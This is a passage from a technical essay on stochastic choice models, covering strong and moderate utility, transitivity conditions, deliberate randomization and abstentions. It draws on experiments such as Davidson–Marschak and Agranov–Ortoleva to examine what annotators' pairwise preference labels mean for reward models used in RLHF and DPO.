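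*Difference measurement and simple scalability with restricted solvability* (Doignon and Falmagne, 1974) uses a weaker requirement. In measurement theory, restricted solvability usually requires only that some options copy gaps already present. If p(a,b) ≥ p(c,d) ≥ 1/2, there must be an option e with p(a,e) = p(c,d) and an option f with p(f,b) = p(c,d). A further condition ensures that enough equal steps will span any gap. Options evenly spaced in utility meet these requirements even if there are only ten of them. There is no reason to expect actual responses to be evenly spaced, so they will usually fail the weaker requirement too.

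Solvability is sufficient but not necessary for a utility scale. Ryan gives the example of options on a line from 0 to 1, where the better of two options is chosen with probability 3/4 plus a quarter of the distance between them. No pair has a choice probability between 1/2 and 3/4, yet position on the line is a valid utility. Solvability makes the quadruple condition strong enough to guarantee a utility scale. Dana Scott showed in 1964 that, without solvability, choice probabilities can satisfy the quadruple condition and still have no utility scale.

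Six responses are enough for an example. Suppose that

- p(a,b) = 0.56 and p(d,e) = 0.55,
- p(b,c) = 0.61 and p(f,d) = 0.60,
- p(a,c) = 0.64 and p(f,e) = 0.65.

The gap from a to b exceeds the gap from d to e, and the gap from b to c exceeds the gap from f to d. Adding these gaps implies that the gap from a to c must exceed the gap from f to e, but the last line reverses this order. The quadruple condition does not rule out this contradiction, and one can choose the remaining probabilities so that the condition holds throughout. This is possible because the small step comes first on the route from a to c but second on the route from f to e. With solvability, other options would show that the order of the steps makes no difference. On a finite set, one has to check for contradictions among any number of gaps at once.

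Even when a utility exists, choice probabilities over a finite set of options do not determine it precisely. Let p(a,c) = 0.70, p(a,b) = 0.65 and p(b,c) = 0.60, and set u(a) = 1 and u(c) = 0. Any value of u(b) between 0 and 0.5 then fits some increasing link function, so the advantage of a over b could be barely larger than that of b over c, or a hundred times as large. The Bradley-Terry model determines the relative size of these advantages only because it assumes the logistic link. It cannot fit these three probabilities exactly, since p(a,b) = 0.65 and p(b,c) = 0.60 would imply that p(a,c) is about 0.74.

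### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

The conditions of stochastic transitivity are easier to check. Suppose people choose a over b and b over c, each with probability at least 1/2. Then

- weak stochastic transitivity requires p(a,c) ≥ 1/2,
- moderate stochastic transitivity requires p(a,c) to be at least the smaller of p(a,b) and p(b,c),
- strong stochastic transitivity requires p(a,c) to be at least the larger of the two.

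With p(a,b) = 0.6 and p(b,c) = 0.8, the outcome depends on p(a,c) as follows.

| p(a,c) | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | holds | holds | holds |
| 0.70 | holds | holds | fails |
| 0.55 | holds | fails | fails |
| 0.45 | fails | fails | fails |

Every strong utility model satisfies strong transitivity, because the utility gap from a to c is the sum of two nonnegative gaps. The converse is false. Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo proved in 1969 that a version of strong transitivity with suitable strict inequalities is equivalent to simple scalability, a looser model in which p(a,b) = F(u(a), u(b)), where F increases with the first utility and decreases with the second. Each option still has a single utility, but the choice probability need not depend only on the difference between the utilities.

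Ryan (2018), in *Stochastic Expected Utility for Binary Choice*, constructs an example in which people discriminate better between good options than between bad ones. When u(a) is at least u(b), the probability of choosing a over b is 1/2 + u(a)²(u(a) - u(b))/2. If four options have utilities 1, 7/8, 1/2 and 0, people choose the first over the second and the third over the fourth with the same probability, 0.5625, although the utility gaps are 1/8 and 1/2. The quadruple condition then requires the first to beat the third as often as the second beats the fourth. The actual probabilities are 0.75 and 0.83, so no other choice of utilities can make the difference formula fit. A reward model could still rank these options correctly, but equal gaps in its rewards would not have a consistent meaning.

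Real choices often violate even strong transitivity. In an experiment by Tversky and Russo, prison inmates in Michigan saw pairs of rectangles and picked the one with the larger area. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others of equal area. The inmates picked it 85% of the time over the rectangle of similar shape, but only 67% of the time over the rectangle of different shape. Since they chose evenly between the two smaller rectangles, strong transitivity would require them to pick the larger one at least 85% of the time over either.

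The difference in area was the same in both comparisons, but people saw it more easily when the shapes were alike. The earlier example of a short answer, its corrected copy and a long answer follows the same pattern. In a well-known version, which Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes attribute to the statistician Leonard Savage, a child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The child still cannot decide when a bell is added to the bicycle, but would always choose the bicycle with the bell over the one without.

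### Moderate utility

He and Natenzon, in *Moderate Utility*, collect several such cases, among them the rectangles, and fit them with a model that the psychologist Henry Halff proposed in 1976:

p(a,b) = F((u(a) - u(b)) / d(a,b)).

The new term d(a,b) is a distance that measures how different the two options are. It must satisfy the triangle inequality, so d(a,c) is at most d(a,b) + d(b,c). A larger distance makes the comparison harder and moves the choice probability toward 1/2.

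The model can fit both vote shares for the rectangles with a single difference in utility. If the larger rectangle has a utility of 1, the other two have a utility of 0, and F is logistic, then the observed 85% requires a distance of 0.58 between the larger rectangle and the one of similar shape. The observed 67% requires a distance of 1.41 between the larger rectangle and the other one. These distances satisfy the triangle inequality if the distance between the two equal rectangles is between 0.84 and 1.99.

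He and Natenzon prove that, on a finite set, choice probabilities fit this model if and only if they satisfy moderate transitivity, with p(a,c) strictly above the smaller of the other two probabilities unless all three are equal. One direction follows from a short argument. If a is better than b and b better than c, the utility gap from a to c is the sum of the two smaller gaps, while the distance is at most the sum of the two distances. The ratio for a and c is therefore at least a weighted average of the other two ratios, and so at least the smaller of them. Dropping the triangle inequality leaves only weak transitivity. The models therefore form a sequence from most to least restrictive:

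| Model | p(a,b) | Condition on a finite set |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | σ(u(a) - u(b)) | Luce's product rule |
| Strong utility | F(u(a) - u(b)) | no contradictory sums of gaps |
| Simple scalability | F(u(a), u(b)) | strong transitivity |
| Moderate utility | F((u(a) - u(b))/d(a,b)) | moderate transitivity |
| Weak utility | the same, without the triangle inequality | weak transitivity |

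Moderate transitivity is still a substantial restriction. If the majorities follow the ranking abc and no two choice probabilities are equal, there are six ways to order the three probabilities by size, and moderate transitivity permits four of them. With five options, it permits fewer than one in 17 of the orders that weak transitivity permits.

Thurstone's normal model is a special case of moderate utility in which d(a,b) is the standard deviation s of the difference between the two random utilities. Similar responses have correlated noise, so s is small and they count as close. However, random utility and moderate utility only partly overlap. A population with a majority cycle can satisfy random utility, but it violates weak transitivity, which moderate utility requires.

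Conversely, moderate transitivity does not imply random utility. He and Natenzon show this with an example with six options, where x > y means that a person ranks x above y. Several preferences in the example are certain, and combining them with any two of 3 > 4, 5 > 1 and 6 > 2 would create a cycle. No ranking can therefore contain more than one of these three, so under random utility their probabilities can add up to at most 1. In one version of the example the probabilities are 0.54, 0.38 and 0.38, which add up to 1.30, even though moderate transitivity holds throughout. No example with fewer options exists, because moderate transitivity implies the triangle inequalities for choice probabilities, and these guarantee random utility for up to five options.

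Ignoring the distances can distort the rewards. Suppose a developer fits the Bradley-Terry model to equal numbers of labels on the three pairs of rectangles. The best fit gives the larger rectangle a reward 1.29 higher than the one with a similar shape and 1.02 higher than the one with a different shape. The model then predicts that the similar rectangle will lose to the different one 57% of the time, although they have equal areas and people split evenly between them. The similar rectangle gets a lower reward because it was easier to compare with the larger one, so it lost that comparison more often.

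### Davidson and Marschak's wagers

One of the first experiments on these conditions tested both weak and strong transitivity. Davidson and Marschak recruited 17 students from an elementary logic class at Stanford, six women and eleven men. Each came to three sessions and made 319 choices between wagers with small gains and losses. Each wager's outcome depended on a die with one nonsense syllable on three faces and another on the remaining three. The students accepted these as even chances. They started with $2.00 and played 107 of their choices for real, without knowing in advance which ones.

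In a pilot study, people almost always repeated their earlier answer to the same pair, apparently because they remembered it. Davidson and Marschak therefore never showed a student the same pair twice. With one answer per pair, they could not estimate any choice probability, so they counted cycles, which are triples in which a student chose a over b, b over c and c over a. A single cycle could occur by chance even if transitivity held, but many cycles would be evidence against it.

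For each student, 76 triples tested the transitivity of preferences between wagers, and another 76 tested the transitivity of utility gaps. One card, for example, offered a choice between an even chance of losing 6 cents or winning 24 cents and an even chance of winning 5 or 13 cents. A person who maximises expected utility prefers the first wager if the step from 13 to 24 cents is worth more than the step from -6 to 5 cents, so each such choice compares two utility gaps.

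To decide how many cycles were too many, Davidson and Marschak assumed that the true choice probabilities of the triples were spread evenly over all possible values, over those that satisfy weak transitivity, or over those that satisfy strong transitivity. The expected numbers of cycles among 76 triples are then 19, 14.25 and 10.45, respectively. The students averaged 7.88 cycles for wagers and 8.12 for utility gaps. Davidson and Marschak accepted strong transitivity for 15 of the 17 students in each test and weak transitivity for all of them, although one student had 17 cycles among the utility gaps and their rule for weak transitivity required fewer than 17. The rule was also lenient, with a 24% chance of error for weak transitivity in a single student and 10% for strong transitivity.

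Cycles were more common when the wagers differed little, as a strong utility model would predict. They appeared in 20.3% of triples whose wagers differed by at most half a cent in expected winnings, and in 9.3% of the others. They also became rarer with practice, falling from 13.4% in the first session to 7.4% in the third, although no wager pair came up twice.

A student who always picked the riskier wager would also produce no cycles, so the researchers compared their theory with simpler rules. For triples in which the first two choices made a cycle possible, they used each rule to predict the third choice. Transitivity predicted 81.6% of these choices correctly, compared with 72.2% for the rule of taking the higher expected winnings and 69.0% for each student's general taste for large or small risks.

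These results are weaker evidence for strong transitivity than they seem, because cycles can be rare even when it fails. He and Natenzon report an experiment that Alireza Soltani, Benedetto De Martino and Colin Camerer ran with 21 Caltech students. Participants chose lottery A over lottery B, which was clearly inferior to A, 95% of the time. They chose A over lottery C 78% of the time, but split evenly between B and C, which violates strong transitivity. If the three choices were independent, they would form a cycle 12.4% of the time, less than the 13.75% that Davidson and Marschak expected under strong transitivity.

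### Tversky's gambles

The five gambles in Tversky's 1969 experiment ranged from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Neighbouring gambles differed by 25 cents in the prize and 1/24 in the chance of winning. Participants saw the prizes as numbers but the chances as sectors of a circle, so a difference of 1/24 was easy to overlook. Tversky expected some people to choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize, but to choose by the chance of winning when it differed noticeably. Such a person prefers the $5.00 gamble to the $4.75 gamble, the $4.75 gamble to the $4.50 gamble, and so on down to $4.00, but then prefers the $4.00 gamble to the $5.00 gamble because it wins much more often.

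If these preferences appear as stable majorities, they violate weak transitivity and rule out every model in the table above. Adding a distance to the formula does not help, because the majority choice depends only on the sign of u(a) - u(b). Each attribute has a sensible scale, but the person switches between attributes, and no single utility can represent the resulting preferences.

How many people behave this way is uncertain. In the reanalysis by Regenwetter and colleagues, only one of Tversky's eight hand-picked participants clearly violated random utility. The other seven may still have violated weak transitivity, since random utility allows some majority cycles. The result also shows that 20 repetitions per pair is a small sample when a majority may be only slightly above one half.

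### When a reward gap measures strength of preference

RLHF and DPO use both the size and the sign of a reward gap. With a logistic link, the vote on the rectangles of similar shape implies a gap of 1.73, and the vote on the rectangles of different shape implies a gap of 0.71. If the rectangles were responses and each gap were estimated from its own pair, training would push the language model more than twice as far for the pair of similar shape, even though the difference in quality is the same in both pairs.

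A developer who reads the gap as strength of preference must therefore assume that all pairs are equally easy to compare, or at least that ease of comparison does not vary systematically with the kind of response. Testing for strong transitivity is a partial check. To distinguish rates as far apart as 85% and 67%, a developer would need about 45 independent labels on each of the two pairs, which would put the estimates about two standard errors apart. Developers rarely collect that many labels on one pair, but they could for a small sample of triples. Passing the check would support simple scalability, but interpreting differences also requires the stronger conditions on gaps, and interpreting the fitted numbers requires the logistic link.

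Even then, the scale depends on the convention that two utility gaps are equal when people choose the better option equally often in each pair. Davidson and Marschak describe a way to test that convention against choices between gambles. If both kinds of choice reflect the same utility, then p(a,b) ≥ p(c,d) exactly when people choose a 50–50 gamble between a and d over a 50–50 gamble between b and c at least half the time. Their experiment tested whether each kind of comparison was transitive, but not whether the two were linked in this way. For preference labels, the corresponding question would be whether an annotator who picks a over b more reliably than c over d would also accept getting d instead of c on one prompt in exchange for getting a instead of b on another.

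## Choosing at random on purpose

Random utility and strong utility models treat the variation in a person's choices as outside her control, either because her tastes shift or because she misjudges the difference in utility between options. Machina (1985), in *Stochastic choice functions generated from deterministic preferences over lotteries*, proposed that she may vary her choices because she wants to. For example, a parent with one concert ticket and two children may prefer to toss a coin because giving the ticket outright to either child seems unfair to her. Over many such tickets, each child gets about half, even though the parent's preferences never change and she makes no mistake.

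### Why a mixture can be best

A person who chooses a with probability q, and b otherwise, holds a lottery between a and b. Let V(q) be the value she places on it. Expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, sets

V(q) = q u(a) + (1 - q) u(b).

This is a straight line when plotted against q, so its highest point is at one end. She always chooses a if u(a) is larger and b if u(b) is larger. If the two are equal, every q is equally good, so she may choose at random. Ryan (2017), in *Random Binary Choices that Satisfy Stochastic Betweenness*, cites experiments in which as many as 30% of people changed their choice between the same two lotteries, and finds it implausible that indifference explains so much variation.

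Machina's proposal needs a curve that peaks between the two ends. A simple one adds a bonus for mixing:

V(q) = q u(a) + (1 - q) u(b) + k q(1 - q), with k > 0.

The bonus is zero at both ends and largest at an even split. The slope of V is u(a) - u(b) + k(1 - 2q), which is zero at

q = 1/2 + (u(a) - u(b)) / (2k).

With k = 1, u(a) = 0.2 and u(b) = 0, the best q is 0.6, which gives a value of 0.36, compared with 0.2 for a alone and 0 for b. q rises as the utility gap widens, and once the gap reaches k she always chooses a. Someone with exact, constant preferences can therefore split her choices six to four without making any errors.

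Such a person violates expected utility and also betweenness, a weaker condition that requires a mixture of two lotteries to rank between them. Ryan calls this kind of choice "purposely noisy" and choice in strong utility models "noisily purposeful".

### The logistic formula without noise

Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, extend the idea to menus of any size. In their additive perturbed utility model, a person sets her choice probabilities on each menu so as to maximise

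Σ [u(x) p(x) - c(p(x))],

where the sum runs over the options on the menu. The cost function c is strictly convex, so its slope c′ rises with p. This makes it expensive to concentrate all the probability on one option. The bonus k q(1 - q) corresponds to the cost c(p) = (k/2)p², apart from a constant.

At the best point, she gains nothing by moving a little probability from one option to another. The marginal value u(x) - c′(p(x)) must therefore be the same number, m, for every option that she chooses with positive probability. Now let c(p) = η p ln p, with η > 0. Summed over the menu, -p ln p is the entropy of her choices, a measure of how widely they spread, so this cost function rewards her for entropy at the rate η. Its slope is η(ln p + 1), and the condition becomes

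ln p(x) = (u(x) - m)/η - 1.

This makes p(x) proportional to exp(u(x)/η). Since the probabilities on a menu D add up to one,

p(x; D) = exp(u(x)/η) / Σ exp(u(y)/η), with the sum over all y in D.

For a pair, the probability of choosing a over b is σ((u(a) - u(b))/η), which is the Bradley-Terry model with rewards u/η. The same formula came earlier from Gumbel noise in the utilities of a person who did not want to randomize, but here the utilities have no noise.

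Other cost functions lead to other link functions. For a pair, the best q satisfies c′(q) - c′(1 - q) = u(a) - u(b). The left side rises with q, so q is an increasing function of the utility gap, as in any strong utility model. Conversely, a perturbed utility model can reproduce any link function F that takes every value strictly between 0 and 1, by setting c′(q) to half the utility gap at which F equals q. A developer therefore cannot tell from pairwise labels alone, however many they collect, whether annotators misperceive the gap or randomize on purpose.

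Larger menus provide more information. Under perturbed utility, the ratio of exp(c′(p(x))) to exp(c′(p(y))) equals exp(u(x) - u(y)) on every menu that contains both options. One can therefore rescale the choice probabilities so that the odds between two options do not depend on the rest of the menu. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that this condition characterises the model when no choice probability is zero and the data cover all menus of two and three options. Luce's choice axiom is the special case in which the probabilities need no rescaling.

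Some choice probabilities fit perturbed utility but not random utility. With the cost function -ln p, four options with utilities -1, 3, 0 and 0 produce probabilities that violate a Block-Marschak inequality by about 0.002, so an experimenter would need an enormous sample to detect the violation.

The entropy term can represent a taste for mixing, but Fudenberg and colleagues also derive it from a person's caution about her own tastes. Suppose she suspects that each option has an unknown bonus, and fears that the options she neglects will turn out to have the largest ones. For one way of limiting these bonuses, the worst case for an option chosen with probability p is a bonus of -η ln p, and the expected bonus is then η times the entropy. They mention effort as another possible source of the term, since people will accept some errors to avoid the effort of choosing carefully. In that case,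 the variation again consists of mistakes.

Training the language model has the same mathematical form. Zeng and colleagues present random utility and perturbed utility side by side. When the penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a reference policy, the perturbed utility problem is the RLHF objective. The logistic formula therefore describes both the annotator's choices and the best policy.

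What that policy should be depends heavily on whether the annotator wants a mixture. Suppose one annotator follows the entropy model with η = 1 and chooses option a over option b six times in ten, so that the utility gap is 0.41. If b alone has a value of zero, she values her own mixture at 0.92, an even coin toss at 0.90 and a alone at 0.41. A language model that starts with equal probabilities for a and b, and trains with β = 0.1, learns to write a 98% of the time. If she applies the same preferences to the model's output, she values it at 0.48. She would therefore prefer the language model as it was before training, even though the reward model estimated her utility gap correctly. Training with β = 1 would produce exactly the mixture she wants. If her votes had split because she misjudged a small gap, writing a almost every time would have been an improvement.

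### Options that complement each other

*Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2018) studies how to recognise a person who chooses at random purely to get a better result. The options are lotteries over sums of money. Choosing among them at random produces an overall lottery over money, and the paper assumes that the person cares only about this overall lottery, not how it was produced.

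Their main axiom, Rational Mixing, compares choices from different menus. Suppose she could have obtained the overall lottery she gets from menu B by mixing the options in menu A. Then the lottery she gets from A should be at least as good as any mixture of the options in B. An observer cannot see which of two lotteries she prefers, but can assume she prefers one that dominates the other. A lottery dominates another if it offers at least as high a chance of reaching every sum of money, and a higher chance for some sum. The axiom therefore requires that no mixture of the options in B dominate the lottery she gets from A, and it imposes the same requirement on longer chains of menus.

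Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that choices satisfy Rational Mixing if and only if they maximise a fixed preference. This preference is a complete and transitive ranking of all money lotteries that respects dominance, and maximising it means that the overall lottery from each menu is at least as good as every other mixture of the options on it. The ranking need not favour mixing. A person who maximises expected utility mixes only when indifferent, and one who puts extra weight on a lottery's bad outcomes may never mix.

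A person who likes mixing will sometimes violate regularity, the condition that adding an option to a menu cannot raise the probability of choosing any option already on it. She might, for example, judge options by two standards, be unsure which is right, and value a mixture by the lower of its two average scores.

| Option | Score on standard 1 | Score on standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 8 | 4 |
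| b | 3 | 9 |
| c | 5.9 | 5.9 |

When all three options are available, she chooses a with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.4, for an average score of 6 on each standard. No mixture does better, because no option's two scores add up to more than 12. If only a and c are available, she always chooses c, because adding any a to the mixture lowers the average on the second standard below 5.9. So adding b to the menu raises the probability of choosing a from 0 to 0.6, because b makes up for a's low score on the second standard.

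No random utility model allows this, because it violates a Block-Marschak inequality. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that, in their theory, a person with a continuous preference violates regularity somewhere exactly when she strictly prefers some mixture to both of its components. This is also exactly when her choices vary for reasons other than indifference. Their model and random utility therefore overlap only where a person has one fixed utility and breaks ties at random.

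Regularity is easy to test with menus of two and three options. A violation rules out random utility, but it doesn't prove that people mix on purpose, because a third response can also draw a reader's attention to a feature she had overlooked. If choices satisfy regularity on every menu, that rules out the kind of mixing in the table but not perturbed utility. Perturbed utility always satisfies regularity because its cost depends on each probability separately, so no two options complement each other.

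The person in the table is a simplified case of a more specific model, which Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call cautious stochastic choice. She has several utility functions for money. For each one, she works out the sure sum that would be as good as the lottery, then values the lottery at the lowest of these sums. Her caution lowers the value she puts on risky lotteries but not on sure sums, because $10 for certain is worth $10 under every utility function. This produces the bias toward certainty behind the Allais paradoxes, in which people prefer a sure sum to a lottery but switch when both options become risky. In this model, a person with finitely many utility functions varies her choices for reasons other than indifference if and only if she has this bias.

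### The same question three times in a row

If people choose at random on purpose, they should do so even when they know they are answering the same question again. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested this with 80 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. The students chose between lotteries that paid out according to the roll of a four-sided die. In the first part, they answered ten questions several times each, with other questions in between and no warning of the repetition. In a later part, they answered seven of these questions three times in a row and were told so in advance.

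The computer picked one round from the two parts at random and paid only for that round, so varied answers could produce a mixture. A student who chose lottery a twice and lottery b once had a two-thirds chance of playing a if the computer picked that question.

In four "hard" questions neither lottery was clearly better. For example, one lottery paid 38, 38, 38 or 77 tokens and the other paid 16, 16, 94 or 94, with 20 tokens worth a dollar. In the "easy" questions one lottery was clearly better, and in the remaining questions one lottery dominated the other. The table shows the percentage of students who gave different answers to the same question at least once.

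| Questions | Repetitions far apart | Repetitions in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 90% | 70% |
| Easy | 3% | 6% |
| One lottery dominates | 6% | 0% |
| Any | 90% | 71% |

In the first part, each question also appeared once with a third option, which was to pay one token for a simulated coin toss between the two lotteries. Twenty-nine percent of the students chose this option at least once. Changing tastes cannot explain this, because someone who maximises expected utility at the moment of choice never pays for a coin toss, whatever her utility function.

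Changing tastes are harder to accept as an explanation for answers given in a row than for answers given days apart, because the tastes would have to change within seconds. Agranov and Ortoleva concede that a random utility model with a fresh shock for each consecutive question could still fit their data, but the response times make this less plausible. On hard questions, students took a median of 7 seconds the first time and 2 seconds for each repetition. They took about as long to repeat a question with a dominated lottery, where they had little to do but move the mouse. They apparently did not think the hard questions through again before changing their answers.

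Most of them also said they had done it deliberately. Two coders who did not know the study's purpose classified the students' written explanations. Among the 52 students who had varied their answers in a row and whom both coders classified alike, 41 said they did so on purpose, six had changed their minds and one was indifferent. Explanations given after the fact can be rationalisations, but these are consistent with the response times.

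If the variation came from careless errors, it would also have appeared in the questions with a dominated lottery, but nobody varied their answers to those when the repetitions were in a row. Indifference would confine the variation to lotteries of nearly equal value, but the size of the gap predicted little. In one question, students chose between a lottery that paid 17 or 18 tokens and a sure 17. The options differed by half a token on average, and only 6% of students varied their answers when the repetitions were far apart. The lotteries in the hard question above differ by 7.25 tokens on average, yet 39% varied. A strong utility model based on average winnings predicts more variation in the question with the smaller difference. A moderate utility model can accommodate the result because it allows for nearly identical lotteries being easy to compare.

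Students might also have been discovering their preferences as they went along. This may explain some of the early variation, since the share who varied their choices fell from 90% to 71% between the two parts. Some students may also have been trying to reduce risk by spreading their choices. One wrote of wanting to "increase my chances of getting more tokens with varied options". Spreading choices reduces risk when all the rounds pay out, but here only one did.

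Students may have got the idea of randomising from the costly coin, but Agranov and Ortoleva also ran a follow-up without it at the California Institute of Technology. They asked 26 students the same hard question three times in a row, for ten times the stakes, and 13 varied their answers.

The predicted link with the Allais paradoxes was weak. Students who showed the bias toward certainty were more likely to vary their answers when a question was repeated in a row, with a correlation of 0.22. Only a quarter of the students showed the bias, far fewer than varied their answers, though the test used only a few questions about small sums and may have missed it in some students. *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) replicated the persistent variation and found that neither task difficulty nor cognitive load explained it. People varied their answers more when salient attributes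 of the lotteries, such as the chances of the extreme outcomes, conflicted.

Experiments that let people choose the mixture directly also suggest that people randomise on purpose. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) describes one in which participants compared an even chance of $20 or nothing with various sure sums. On average, they wanted to randomise for every sum between $5.30 and $12, a range much too wide for indifference to explain. Agranov and Ortoleva regard the desire to randomise as one reason people's choices vary, alongside changing preferences and mistakes.

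### Annotators with nothing at stake

The students' answers determined how much money they could win, but an annotator paid a flat rate per label earns the same whatever she answers. In the theory of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, people mix only to get a better lottery over outcomes, so an annotator who cares only about her pay has no reason to mix. She also has no reason to pick the better response, so her labels could have any choice probability.

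She may care about what the language model will write, but a single label among thousands changes very little. She also usually sees each pair only once, so she cannot give a mixture of answers to the same question. She could choose at random, or she could favour short answers on some prompts and long ones on others so that the language model keeps both styles. The developer would see the second strategy as an unstable preference about length.

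Some evidence suggests that effects on other people can prompt randomisation. In an experiment that Agranov and Ortoleva summarise, participants could keep €7.50 and leave another person with nothing, choose €5 each, or let a coin decide. About a third randomised, compared with 6% when the options were money and a mug for themselves. In a further follow-up by Agranov and Ortoleva, 24 of 57 students varied their answers when they divided money between themselves and two others, although only 12 of the 57 were paid for it. In both experiments, however, the participants' own money was involved and the other people were also taking part, whereas the future users of a chatbot are much more remote.

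People could also want to randomise when there is no outcome to improve. Fudenberg and colleagues quote a typical explanation from the experiment with consecutive questions, that participants did not know which option was best and did not want to commit to one. A reader comparing two essays can feel the same. Randomising may also be partly a habit. Agranov, Paul J. Healy and Kirby Nielsen found that people who randomised in one kind of task tended to do so in others, including tasks where one option dominated and randomising only lowered their chances. Such people might also randomise when labelling, but this is a conjecture, since none of these experiments asked participants to judge texts.

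Annotators have something at stake if the developer rewards them for agreeing with the majority. An annotator who expects 60% of the others to choose response a is most likely to be rewarded if she always chooses it. In comparable guessing tasks, many people instead divide their guesses between the possible answers. If annotators do this too, their choice probabilities will reflect what they believe about other annotators, and the resulting reward gap will not measure how much better they find one response than the other.

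Agranov and Ortoleva note that randomising can also be a sign that a person cannot compare the options. A forced choice gives her no way to report this, so she may pick either response. If the form offered another answer, its wording could affect whether she used it. In one experiment they cite, 53% of participants delegated a choice to a free coin toss. In another, the option "I am not sure what to choose" also led to a random draw, but participants selected it less than 10% of the time.

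## What an abstention can mean

If the form offers "no choice" as a third answer, an annotator who cannot compare two responses no longer has to pick one. Annotators will also use that answer for other reasons. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool sweater. Response a gives three short steps. Response b describes the same method over a full page and explains each step. The annotator presses "no choice".

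An annotator may abstain because she finds the responses equally good, cannot rank them, or notices no difference in quality. She may also think both are too poor to choose, or not want to read a full page. The recorded answer is the same in all five cases, but changing the responses or the task conditions can help show which one applies.

### Indifference and incomparability

The notation a ≿ b means that the annotator regards response a as at least as good as response b. She is indifferent if both a ≿ b and b ≿ a hold, and she strictly prefers a if only the first holds. If neither holds, the responses are incomparable for her. Economists call a preference complete if no pair is incomparable.

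Incomparability can arise when a person judges by several standards and has no way to trade one off against another. Suppose an annotator scores responses for brevity and thoroughness, and ranks one above another only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. Response a gets 8 for brevity and 3 for thoroughness, and response b gets 2 and 9. Neither response ranks above the other, and they are not equally good either.

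A slight improvement to one response distinguishes indifference from incomparability. Let a⁺ be response a with a few useful words added, which raise its thoroughness to 4 and leave its brevity at 8. She prefers a⁺ to a. If she was indifferent between a and b, transitivity requires her to prefer a⁺ to b. If a and b were incomparable, she can still press "no choice" between a⁺ and b, because b is still five points more thorough.

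The same test works on forced choices. In *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) show that indifference alone could explain why a person's choices vary if some complete and transitive ranking, with ties allowed, puts exactly the options she sometimes chooses at the top of each menu. In one of their examples, a person splits evenly between x and y and between x and z, but always chooses y over z. If she were indifferent in the first two choices, y and z would both be as good as x, and therefore as good as each other, which contradicts her preference for y over z. Ok and Tserenjigmid find it more reasonable to presume that she cannot compare x with the other two.

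A child may waver between a bicycle and a pony, whether or not the bicycle has a bell, yet prefer the bicycle with the bell to the one without. This pattern rules out indifference between the pony and both bicycles, but it does not prove incomparability. A moderate utility model with a complete ranking can come arbitrarily close to the same choice probabilities if the two bicycles are so similar that even a tiny difference between them is easy to see.

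### Differences too small to notice

In 1956 Duncan Luce proposed a model of preference with limited powers of discrimination. Each option has a utility, and a person prefers a to b if u(a) - u(b) is greater than a threshold δ. If the two utilities differ by at most δ, the person notices no difference. The resulting preference relation is a semiorder.

The standard illustration, which Echenique and Saito (2017) recount in *General Luce Model*, is coffee with different amounts of sugar. Nobody can taste one extra grain, but enough extra grains make the cup noticeably sweeter. Suppose a person with a sweet tooth needs more than 100 extra grains to notice. She can't taste the difference between 0 and 60 grains, or between 60 and 120, yet she prefers 120 grains to none. If she were truly indifferent in the first two comparisons, she would also be indifferent between 0 and 120. Duffy and Smith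 (2024), in *The random thickness of indifference*, call indifference "thick" in a semiorder and "thin" in standard random utility models, where the smallest change in utility breaks it.

A third response can therefore reveal a difference between a and b that the annotator does not notice directly. Let δ be 1, and let a, b and a third response c have utilities of 0.6, 0 and -0.8. She abstains between a and b and between b and c, but she prefers a to c. Ok and Tserenjigmid so define indifference more strictly for this model. Two options count as indifferent only if every option she cannot distinguish from one is also indistinguishable from the other.

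Incomparability can produce the same pattern, as it did with a, b and a⁺. An abstention that comes from a threshold may also persist after one improvement, since b may have started slightly ahead, but two noticeable improvements in a row must end it. Suppose the annotator prefers a⁺ to a, and a further improved version a⁺⁺ to a⁺. Then the utility of a⁺⁺ exceeds that of a by more than 2δ, while the utility of b exceeds that of a by at most δ, or she would have chosen b at the start. So a⁺⁺ beats b by more than δ. If she still abstains between a⁺⁺ and b, no single utility with a fixed threshold describes her choices. In the example with two standards, she could easily still abstain, because a thoroughness score of 5 brings her no closer to a choice than a score of 4.

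Forced choices again allow more than one explanation. Echenique and Saito describe a woman who sometimes chooses beer over wine and sometimes soda over beer, but never soda over wine. They account for her choices by adding a threshold to Luce's choice formula, beyond which she never chooses the worse option. They note that her behaviour could also be a sign of incomplete preferences.

### Rejecting both responses and saving effort

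An annotator may clearly prefer one response and still choose neither. Let o be the outside option, which is whatever she expects to follow from pressing "no choice". She rejects both responses if u(o) exceeds both u(a) and u(b). Suppose both responses tell the user to soak the sweater in very hot water, which would shrink it. She may find b far better explained and still not want to endorse it.

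To test whether an abstention meant rejection of both responses, the developer can correct the water temperature in both. This raises both utilities by about the same amount, so the gap between them barely changes. Someone who had rejected both should now choose b. Someone who was indifferent, could not compare the responses or noticed no difference has no new reason to choose. Unlike a forced choice, a rejection can show that both responses are poor.

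The annotator may also abstain to save effort. She would prefer one response if she read both carefully, but she doesn't expect finding out which to be worth the effort of reading. More time, or a bonus for careful judgments, should make these abstentions rarer. A bonus for every choice of a or b would not be a good test, because she could earn it by clicking at random. Response times also help identify these abstentions, since one made after three seconds on a full page of text is unlikely to reflect a careful comparison.

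When annotators have to choose, saving effort can look like a weak preference. Dutta (2020), in *Gradual pairwise comparison and stochastic choice*, models a person with a strict ranking who makes easy comparisons first and may stop early because she is tired or short of time. She then picks with equal odds among the options she has not yet ruled out. If she prefers a to b but stops before comparing them with probability s, she chooses a with probability

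(1 - s) + s/2 = 1 - s/2.

With s = 0.8, this is 0.6. An annotator who always prefers a but skips the comparison four times in five therefore produces a 60/40 split, from which the Bradley-Terry model infers a utility gap of 0.41. If she could press "no choice" whenever she skipped the comparison, she would choose a in 20% of cases, abstain in 80% and never choose b.

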